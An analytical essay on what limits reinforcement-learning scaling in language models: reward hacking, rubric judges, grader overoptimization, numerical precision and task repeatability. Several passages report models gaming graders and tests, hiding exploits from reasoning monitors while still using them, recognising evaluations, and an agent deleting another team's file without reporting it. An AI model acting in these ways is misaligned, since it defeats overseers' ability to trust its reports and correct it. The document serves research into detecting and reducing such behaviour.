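These are real gains, and a large developer can afford better judges and more attempts than Wong and colleagues could. But Wong and colleagues conclude that no method removed reward hacking completely without affecting performance, and that monitoring can't replace careful environment design. They studied one small model that wrote no reasoning before its answers, and they knew in advance what each exploit was. Their experiments also measure model performance after a fixed number of steps. Showing that a repair raises the limit on useful compute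 would require continuing the repaired run well past the point where the unrepaired one stopped improving.

Some developers accept some cheating and try to limit its side effects. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that explicitly permits the exploit, then removes it before deployment. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that in Anthropic's experiments, models given permission to cheat showed much less deception and sabotage elsewhere, while strict warnings against cheating made both worse. According to Anthropic, permission keeps a model from learning to associate cheating with wider dishonesty. The company says it already uses the technique.

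Inoculation could therefore keep a capable model honest enough to release, but it does little to reduce wasted compute, because the model still cheats during training and those rollouts still teach it the exploit. It also doesn't reliably prevent cheating after training. In the 2025 benchmark, some inoculated models rarely cheated once the researchers removed the instruction, while others had learned the exploit almost completely. The instruction that best prevented this cheating also harmed coding ability the most.

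### When a repair hides the exploit

The most serious objection to this view is that a developer may remove the cheating it can see and leave the rest. The 2025 post mentions this danger when it defines a quick fix as one that trains away visible reward hacking without ensuring that the improvement extends to hacking that is harder to detect. Commercial incentives do little to favor a thorough fix over a quick one, because both reduce user complaints and improve the developer's own charts.

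The 2025 post describes an OpenAI experiment that produced this effect. After training against a monitor that read its reasoning, the model stopped mentioning its exploits but used them only slightly less often. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports a similar result from a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

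The post proposes an experiment to measure the danger directly. Researchers would train a model in environments with many exploits and use a weaker and a stronger judge to detect them. Exploits that both judges can detect would count as easy, and those that only the stronger judge can detect would count as hard. The researchers would then train against only the easy exploits and measure how often the model used the hard ones. If the model also used the hard ones less, developers could expect a fix to reduce exploits they hadn't found. If its use of them held steady or rose, a drop in detected hacking would be a misleading sign of progress. According to the post, earlier research from Anthropic is some evidence that training against easy exploits isn't enough.

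Exploits may also be getting harder to spot. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, reports that exploits now involve more steps and more complex ones. It also quotes a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit justification in the model's reasoning. These justifications help a developer who reads the reasoning, but a monitor would find none in the other 28% of episodes. A reader commenting on the 2025 post observed that people could still recognise most exploits with enough effort, because models were not yet far better than people at coding. Recognising exploits gets harder as models improve, so each one could take more work to fix even while the number of exploits falls.

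### Hacking rates in finished models

If developers are getting better at preventing exploits, newer models should cheat less. The finding MIRI quotes comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the scoring code. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a model in DeepSeek's R1 family. A developer can evidently release a strong model that seldom takes such shortcuts.

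More recent figures come from Gray Swan, an AI security company that launched a public record of safety tests in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company has tested 20 models this way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

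| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The best support for this view comes from comparing models from the same company. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and all the Gemini 4 models did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. People in the industry also told Barber and Denain that models had become less inclined to hack. However, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so small differences between the leading models mean little. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

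Even the lowest rates may be too high for some uses. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's view that developers should aim for almost 0%, because working agents have many chances to cheat each day. If a company's agents had 10,000 such chances a day, it could expect about 80 dishonest actions a day at a rate of 0.8%.

A good score also can't rule out cheating in situations that the test doesn't cover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about the company's own tests, saying that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings, and that readers should take account of signs that the model recognises when it is being evaluated. A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, questions whether GPT-6 Astra's improvement was real. OpenAI released the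 model less than two months after Sol, which the post considers clearly misaligned. If the company trained both in similar ways, it would have needed new techniques that corrected serious reward hacking very quickly. The post has no direct evidence about how OpenAI trained either model, and Gray Swan's low rate for the later GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that the company has made at least some progress.

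The larger difficulty is that a finished model's hacking rate doesn't show how much training compute was lost to exploits. A developer could reach 0.8% by repairing its environments before the run, which might take little compute. It could also restart the run many times, or let the model cheat through much of its training and discourage the habit at the end. These approaches could all produce the same score on Gray Swan's test while using very different amounts of compute. Outsiders could tell them apart only if developers published how often they stopped or rewound a run, how many of the rewarded rollouts were exploits, and how much the model improved after each repair.

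## The view that other limits come first

Even with a perfect grader, reinforcement learning would eventually stop being worth its cost. The model may be too small to learn more from its tasks, the training software may become unstable, or the next improvement may cost more than anyone wants to spend. Some tasks also can't be reset and repeated thousands of times. If one of these limits stops a run before exploits do, making the grader more robust helps little.

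### A performance curve with a ceiling

Developers can predict fairly well how a model will respond to more compute in pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learns to predict text. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to make reinforcement learning equally predictable. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours on one AI chip), and their longest run took 100,000. In most experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems, going through the set several times. Every 100 training steps, they measured its pass rate on 1,000 other problems from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each.

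After about the first 1,500 GPU-hours, the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (C_mid / *C*)ᴮ)

Here *R*(*C*) is the pass rate after compute *C*, *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, and *A* is the asymptote. C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate is halfway between *R*₀ and *A*, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

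Gains on this curve slow down even without exploits. Suppose a model starts at 20%, the asymptote is 60% and *B* is 1. At C_mid, the model has gained half of the reachable 40 points and scores 40%. At nine times C_mid, it has gained 1 / (1 + 1/9), or 90%, of them and scores 56%. Gaining 99% of the reachable points takes 99 times C_mid, so the next 3.6 points take ten times as much compute as all the training before them.

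Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of their longest run and used it to predict the second half. The prediction, which had an asymptote of 64.5%, closely matched what happened. A power law, which researchers normally use for pretraining, predicted from the same data that the model would eventually solve every problem.

### What moved the ceiling

The asymptote depended heavily on engineering choices unrelated to the grader, and numerical precision is the clearest example. Large training systems generate rollouts on one set of chips and update the policy on another. The two sets run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update uses the ratio of these probabilities, and small mismatches can distort it. When Khatri and colleagues switched the network's final layer to 32-bit arithmetic on both sets, the fitted asymptote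 rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer who blamed exploits for the first curve's flattening would have missed the precision problem.

The loss, the formula that turns advantages into changes to the policy, also mattered. Rollouts come from a slightly older copy of the policy, so by the time of the update some tokens have become much more or less likely. The loss in *DAPO* drops a token from the update once its probability has moved too far in the rewarded direction. CISPO, an alternative loss, keeps such tokens but caps their weight, and it reached a much higher asymptote.

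| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic in the final layer | 0.52 to 0.61 | No clear gain |
| CISPO instead of DAPO's loss | Much higher | Faster |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| A larger model | Much higher | Beat the small model with a sixth of its compute |
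| Generating rollouts continuously, without waiting for each update | Similar | Much faster |
| Different ways of scaling advantages | Similar | Similar |
| More rollouts per problem, with fewer problems | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Some of these effects shrank in longer runs. Khatri and colleagues compared most individual changes over only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and their starting recipe became unstable at about that point because too many rollouts overran the length limit. The recipe's asymptote of 0.52 is therefore extrapolated from a run that couldn't have continued much further. They later combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions approached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it. The precision fix made little difference to the small model in this test, though it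 still helped a larger one. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, warn that a higher score may come from a higher ceiling, better efficiency or a change in how researchers measure the model. The first two are easy to confuse in a short run.

With small batches, progress on outside benchmarks stalled early while the pass rate on the run's own held-out problems kept rising. Such a gap can appear even when the policy has found no exploit, so a developer could mistake it for reward hacking.

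### What maths can and can't show

Graders are hardest to exploit on maths problems with checkable answers. Khatri and colleagues used a program that compared the model's final answer with the answer key. The model couldn't edit the key or get a wrong answer marked as correct. It could still guess, or reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, but it had far fewer ways to exploit the grader than an agent that can change files and rewrite tests.

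The study by Khatri and colleagues is good evidence that runs have other ceilings, because a ceiling remains even with exploits largely removed. It can't show which limit comes first when exploits are common. The researchers found equally regular curves when they trained on maths and code together, using unit tests to grade the code. But they scored the held-out problems with the same kinds of automatic checks as in training, so any exploit that worked on new problems would have counted as progress. They left agentic training for future work.

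When performance levels off, a developer can switch to harder or more varied tasks, which may produce a new curve with a higher ceiling. Part of what looks like a limit of the model could therefore be a shortage of good tasks, as many environment builders claim.

### When the plateau appears

Many runs end before they get near a plateau. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the sigmoid with a simpler rule, in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles:

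*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + B_lin × log(*C* / C_ref)

C_ref is a reference amount of compute, and B_lin sets the slope. This log-linear rule has no ceiling, so it can't describe a pass rate indefinitely, but it closely matches the middle of a sigmoid. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters for 200 steps and fitted both curves to its scores, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Scores from a run on maths alone stayed closer to the log-linear rule, while scores from a run that also included 5,000 coding problems began to flatten, and the rule increasingly overestimated them.

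Cheng and colleagues' explanation splits each answer into two stages, in which the model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. If training has already made the model as good as it will get at carrying out valid strategies, the score can rise only if the model chooses them more often. Once it chooses them almost every time, it has little room to improve, and the curve flattens. Cheng and colleagues prove that both formulas approximate this process over a limited stretch. Their error bounds stay below 1% while the probability of choosing a valid strategy rises by up to about 30 percentage points. A developer who has seen only that stretch can't tell from the curve how close the plateau is.

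The theory doesn't explain why adding code made the run flatten sooner. Grader errors are one possible cause, because code tests are easier to exploit than answer keys. Separating the effect of these errors from that of the change in tasks would take another run with a better code grader.

Whether a curve flattens can also depend on how performance is measured. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games and rated them with Elo scores, which are used in chess to rank players by their results against each other. The ratings rose by roughly 220 to 240 points for each tenfold increase in compute, while average game scores changed much less predictably. An Elo rating can keep rising as long as the newest agent beats the older ones, whereas a pass rate has to level off as it approaches 100%. The networks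 were small and only played games, so the slopes don't carry over to language models. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

The strategies a model learns in pretraining may set another limit. Cheng and colleagues compared the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions before and after maths training, with 16 answers to each question. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The trained model did better than the original on a single attempt, but it often solved fewer maths problems when allowed 1,024 attempts at each. Training had mostly made the model rely more on strategies it already had.

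However, about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts, though some of these strategies might have appeared in a larger sample. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. The starting model still matters a great deal. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, which describes a coding model from the software company Cursor, Rush reports that better pretraining led to better results from the reinforcement learning that followed.

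### The price of each improvement

A run can stop being worthwhile while its performance is still improving. Toby Ord argued this in late 2025 in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using two charts that OpenAI had published with its first reasoning model, o1. On the AIME maths contest, a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in the compute the finished model used to think raised it from about 20% to 80%.

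The training line is therefore about half as steep. At roughly 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, going from 20% to 80% takes four such increases, or 10,000 times the compute. This figure is approximate, since taking 33% and 66% literally gives about 4,300 times. A later OpenAI chart, on which the score rises from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, gives about 7,400 times.

Developers could afford these increases at first because they had spent so little on reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning compute of DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. At that share, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute by about a third. Once the two stages use equal compute, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 in July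 2025 and that its rivals were close behind. He expected that a further 10-fold or 100-fold increase might bring another jump or two in reasoning, and called that "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling."

Ord also estimated that a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning. This estimate is much less reliable because it combines two rough conversions. Earlier research suggested that 100 times more pretraining is worth about 1,000 times more thinking, and Ord's charts suggested that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does. If it needed only one and a half times as many, the estimate would drop from a million times more reinforcement learning to about 32,000 times more.

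Ord offered a possible reason for the poor returns in an earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, the model learns at every token whether its prediction was right, which Ord estimates gives it about 3 bits of information per token for most of the process. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail grader gives at most 1 bit for a whole rollout. For a 10,000-token rollout, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, and for an agent that works through a million tokens, the maximum is a hundred times lower.

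One bit per attempt is the best case, because it requires the model to pass half the time. A post from the Dwarkesh Podcast argues that a developer has to count the information each attempt provides as well as the compute it uses. At a pass rate of 2%, near the minimum that Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept, the average result carries only about 0.14 bits. Grader errors, including those caused by exploits, also reduce the information. If half of all attempts are correct and the grader gets one verdict in ten wrong at random, each verdict carries only about 0.53 bits about whether the model really succeeded.

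Ord acknowledges that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial credit can convey more than 1 bit, and that a bit about success on a useful task may be more valuable than a bit about the wording of a random web page. The argument also doesn't fully explain his charts. If reinforcement learning always gave the same small fraction of pretraining's information, its curve would sit further to the right on a logarithmic chart but would be just as steep. The slope falls only if training becomes less informative over time, for example because rollouts get longer. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of steps, 100 times more compute allows only about ten times more steps.

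### Ord's estimate and later models

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions how much anyone can conclude from a few points on charts that originally had no numbers on the compute axis. It adds that better algorithms can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's. If Ord's slope doubled, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much compute instead of 10,000 times. The comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows only that the slope can change by this much.

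In the curve fitted to the 100,000 GPU-hour run, *B* is 1.70, so going from 10% to 90% of the reachable gain takes only about 13 times more compute. This doesn't contradict Ord's figure, because the gain was limited to what one small model could learn from one set of problems. But it is another reason to be cautious about applying either number to a run with a different model, algorithm or set of tasks.

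Developers have also continued past the point where Ord expected further gains to become expensive. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company used 20 times more reinforcement learning than for its previous model, starting from the same pretrained model. Post-training used more compute than pretraining. By Ord's rule, a 20-fold increase would add about 20 points on a benchmark like AIME, and a company selling a coding tool might well consider that worth the price.

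Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) fits one part of Ord's account and complicates another. The model's pass rate on its training tasks rose log-linearly with the number of steps, and its accuracy on new tasks also rose smoothly. Ord argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer reasoning, so customers have to pay for more tokens per question. But Meta penalised long thinking during training. On some tests the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved again as its reasoning grew longer.

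Epoch AI estimates that the cost of using a given level of AI ability has also been falling roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months.

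The large improvement in models in the year after Ord wrote doesn't refute his estimate, because more reinforcement learning was only one of the causes. Anthropic, for instance, attributes most recent gains in capability to better algorithms. Testing Ord's claim properly requires training curves that show the compute used for current models, and developers rarely publish them.

### Tasks that nobody can repeat

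A reliable grader is also of limited use if the model can't practise. In June 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked why models had learned to use ordinary websites and apps so much more slowly than to code. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a shop, but in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point.

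Coding meets this condition. A developer can give a thousand agents their own copies of the same repository and let them all try to add the same feature. Amazon's checkout doesn't meet it, because Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying to use it.

Identical starting points matter because GRPO compares rollouts of the same task. If the shop changes its prices or runs out of stock between attempts, one rollout may score higher by luck, and the update will reinforce whatever the agent happened to do. The luck averages out over enough attempts, but a real shop won't allow that many.

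Developers can build copies of websites, and Patel expects computer use to improve rapidly once models can build accurate copies themselves. This part of his argument overlaps with the view that environments are the main limit. Copies may also bring back exploits, since a copy of an online shop can contain bugs that the real shop lacks. An agent that practises there thousands of times has many chances to find them.

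Other skills are much harder to simulate. Patel's examples include building a business, winning a court case and helping a candidate win an election. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun the same election a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision mattered. A perfect grader would correctly confirm that the candidate had won, but it wouldn't make those reruns possible.

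Patel accepts that this limit may not matter if skills learned in repeatable tasks carry over. Developers are betting that a model trained in enough different environments will learn to plan, recover from mistakes and pick up new skills as it works. Patel doubts that the effect is strong enough, partly because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has remarked that models may get worse when they handle longer texts than they saw in training. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark. Cheng and colleagues provide more direct evidence that transfer is unreliable. Training on the same maths problems changed the performance of a Qwen model and a Gemma model in opposite directions on many tasks outside maths.

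### Would better environments bring a jump?

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt doubted that progress would speed up once developers replaced poor environments with good ones, because he thought the existing trend already reflected steady improvements in environments. He argued that a steady trend is the sum of many advances that each look like a breakthrough to the people working on them. In his view, the next improvement in environments is another such advance, and progress would probably slow down without it.

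Greenblatt argued that even if companies had only just begun to take environments seriously, the people and money would come from other projects that were probably almost as useful. He expected models to become able to build good environments by themselves gradually, because they would be able to help people build mediocre environments well before they could build excellent ones alone.

He was equally doubtful that fixing badly managed training runs would produce a jump. He estimated that a company that gets four times as much out of its compute gains only about half a year of progress. By that estimate, if exploits wasted three quarters of a run's compute, removing them all would also gain roughly half a year, because it would quadruple the useful compute. This reasoning covers only wasted compute and doesn't apply if exploits cause a plateau or a collapse.

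Readers of *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* raised some good objections. One pointed out that the trend Greenblatt relied on, which tracks the length of tasks models can complete, was noisy and covered only about two years. Another doubted that a trend already includes every coming improvement, because companies lack the people and capacity to test every promising idea. A third suggested that companies typically take about two years to turn a new method into a first-rate model, so reinforcement learning done well might not arrive until 2026 or 2027.

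The objections weaken Greenblatt's forecast more than his reasoning about cause. Even a clear acceleration wouldn't by itself show that better environments had caused it, since companies improve their algorithms, models and chips at the same time. To find out, a developer would have to change only the environments.

### Where the three views part

The limits also affect one another. A precision fix that keeps a run stable for longer gives the policy more time to find exploits, and a better grader may let a run continue until model size limits it. Which limit comes first can therefore change from one run to the next.

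- Does training against a learned grader, such as a reward model, reach a peak after which the true reward falls? If it does, developers need to know whether a better grader moves the peak far enough to matter.
- Do a verifier's errors slow training down, cap it or reverse it? If they only slow it down, exploits are a cost, and developers can compare that cost with the price of better graders.
- Does more training make exploits more likely? If it does, every other limit that developers remove will make robust graders more important.
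- What have the largest training runs shown? Small experiments can isolate a cause, but only frontier runs can reveal whether exploits stop progress at the scale where developers spend most of their compute.

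## Does training against a learned grader reach a peak?

When a policy trains for long enough against a learned grader, such as a reward model or a judge, the true reward can peak and then fall. How much this limits useful compute depends on how early the peak comes and whether a better grader can delay it.

### A stand-in for human judgement

If the true reward is what people prefer, tracking it through a training run takes a very large number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They used the gold model to mark the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Because the gold model could score any response,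 they could track the true reward throughout training without human ratings.

They optimized against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was a sponge, which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 samples, it was a tornado, and the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. Results for a single prompt vary erratically like this, but averages over many prompts form smooth curves.

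### Two laws of overoptimization

Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against the distance the policy had moved from its starting point. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting policy)

The average runs over responses that the trained policy writes, and the logarithm is natural. At the start of training the KL is zero. At a KL of 10, a typical response has become about 22,000 times more likely than it was at the start. The laws are simpler in terms of the square root, so define *d* = √KL. If *R*(*d*) is the gain in true reward over the starting policy, then

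best-of-*n* sampling: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the proxy and on the method. Gao and colleagues link *a* to ordinary noise in the proxy's scores. This noise makes the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, but in their simple model it never makes the true reward fall. They link *b* mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

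The best-of-*n* curve is a parabola, with its peak at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). For reinforcement learning, the peak is where the slope is zero:

*a* − *b* log *d* − *b* = 0

log *d*\* = *a*/*b* − 1

*d*\* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1)

Putting *d*\* back into the law gives the true reward at the peak:

*R*(*d*\*) = *d*\*(*a* − *b*(*a*/*b* − 1)) = *b d*\*

The gain returns to zero when log *d* = *a*/*b*, where *d* is *e* (about 2.7) times its value at the peak. For example, if *a*/*b* = 3, the gain peaks at about 7.4*b* when *d* = *e*² ≈ 7.4 and returns to zero when *d* = *e*³ ≈ 20.

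The curve has the same shape whatever the constants are. At *x* times the distance to the peak, the policy has *x*(1 − log *x*) of the peak gain. Halfway there it has 85%, and at twice the distance it still has 61%. Without a penalty on distance, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A run that peaked at step 1,000 would therefore have 85% of its peak gain by step 500 and none left by about step 2,700. A developer who stops somewhat early or late loses little of the gain, and the second half of the compute spent on reaching the peak adds only about 15% of it.

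Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* law after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. But they chose the reinforcement learning law by trying several formulas on curves they had already seen. That law also can't hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning law fit those methods well, but a parabola in *d* fit about equally well, so the existence of a peak is better established than its exact formula.

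### What moved the peak

Larger proxy reward models moved the peak outwards. In the reinforcement learning runs, *b* shrank steadily as the proxy grew, while *a* hardly changed. Since the peak's position depends exponentially on *a*/*b*, even a modest drop in *b* moves it considerably. If *a* is 3 and *b* falls from 1 to 0.9, the peak moves from 7.4 to 10.3 and the gain at the peak grows by about a quarter.

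Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, once it had more than about 2,000. Using four times as many clearly improved the result, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how quickly the returns from extra data diminish, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The true reward at the peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, repeating the gain from the 500-fold increase between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, a further 4,000-fold increase. The plain logarithm fits the data almost as well, and on that curve the same gain would take another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons. Aouad and colleagues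 tested best-of-*n* sampling and an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing responses. They didn't train a policy, so their results are better evidence of how high the peak can be than of how soon a real run reaches it.

Gao and colleagues found no sign that a larger policy exploits the proxy's weaknesses sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and they warn that neither model could deliberately manipulate its grader. They expect the laws might break down for models that can.

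Developers often try to prevent overoptimization with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't raise the true reward at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

Replacing the proxy during the run is more promising. A developer can collect fresh comparisons on the policy's current responses, train a new reward model on them and continue. If *a* and *b* stay the same in every round and the distances add up, then after *k* equal rounds the law becomes

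*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d* + *b* log *k*)

The same derivation as before puts the peak at *k* exp(*a*/*b* − 1), so both the distance to the peak and the gain there are *k* times as large. With *a*/*b* = 3, four rounds would move the peak from 7.4 to about 30. This estimate is surely optimistic, because later rounds have less left to improve. Gao and colleagues derived the formula without running the experiment, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become very short. But it shows why a peak against one fixed grader need not limit reinforcement learning as a whole.

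### Why reasoning models avoided learned graders

DeepSeek taught its models to reason without using neural reward models, partly because retraining them would have taken a lot of compute and complicated the process. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) also reports that policies had hacked such reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning. For maths and programming, DeepSeek relied on automatic checks instead.

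With those checks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero could train for thousands of steps. It had a small KL penalty, but the developers reset the penalty's reference point to the current policy every 400 steps, so it didn't keep the model close to where it started. The last 400 steps of DeepSeek-R1's training, which used preference rewards, were still useful. Over the final stage, the model's score on ArenaHard, where a language model compares answers to difficult user requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME score barely changed. Guo and colleagues conclude that scaling up reinforcement learning remains an open problem for tasks, such as writing, that lack a reliable grader.

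Many valuable tasks are like this. A good answer to a medical question has to be accurate, complete, relevant and safe, and no answer key can check all of that. Developers have therefore returned to learned graders, but in a more structured form. They write a rubric for each prompt, and a judge decides whether the response meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the judge credits the first two, the reward is 0.8. Judging each criterion separately should leave less room for error than giving a single overall score.

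### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) tested how much the quality of the judge matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. In each field, two runs differed only in the judge, which was GPT-4o-mini in one and the stronger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B in the other. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the results but supplied no reward.

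Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. They then calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. Because this measure counts only unanimous rejections, it probably understates the judge's mistakes.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | 92% in both |
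| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Score on HealthBench, an outside medical test | Peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of the gain by step 450 | Still rising at the end |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. By the end, the panel judged most of the policy's new credits to be wrong. The HealthBench scores rose and then fell, the same pattern Gao and colleagues found with reward models. With the strong judge, the training reward and the panel's score rose together without peaking, although a substantial share of the new credits was still wrong.

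The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes as the weak one, but about a seventh as often. In 36% of all cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In another 35%, the judge credited something the response did not state. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. These proportions barely changed during training or between the two judges.

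A developer without access to a panel may still be able to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those answers were under the policy when the rubric was removed. This gap narrows while the policy is learning to meet the rubric. With the weak judge, it stopped narrowing or widened again partway through the run, while the training reward showed no sign of a problem. In all four runs, this turning point came within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. Measuring the gap requires no outside grader, but a 100-step margin is rough when the peak may come at step 200.

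The researchers trained each combination only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. But the weak judge's pattern recurred in medicine with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so chance is unlikely to explain the main result.

### When the rubric is the weak point

The panel graded with the same rubrics as the training judges, so it missed the same problems. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore asked the three panel models to compare answers from before and after training, first with the rubric and then on overall quality without it. Even in the run with the strong judge, they preferred the trained model on 86% of medical prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% without it.

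The trained model's answers had become more complete, but on a seven-point scale they lost 2.9 points for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. The reason may be that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to errors or faults it should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong, so the model could gain by adding more. It wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false.

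HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and about three quarters of the rubric weight rewards responses for including content. Part of the steady rise in HealthBench scores under the strong judge may therefore reflect the same tendency to add more.

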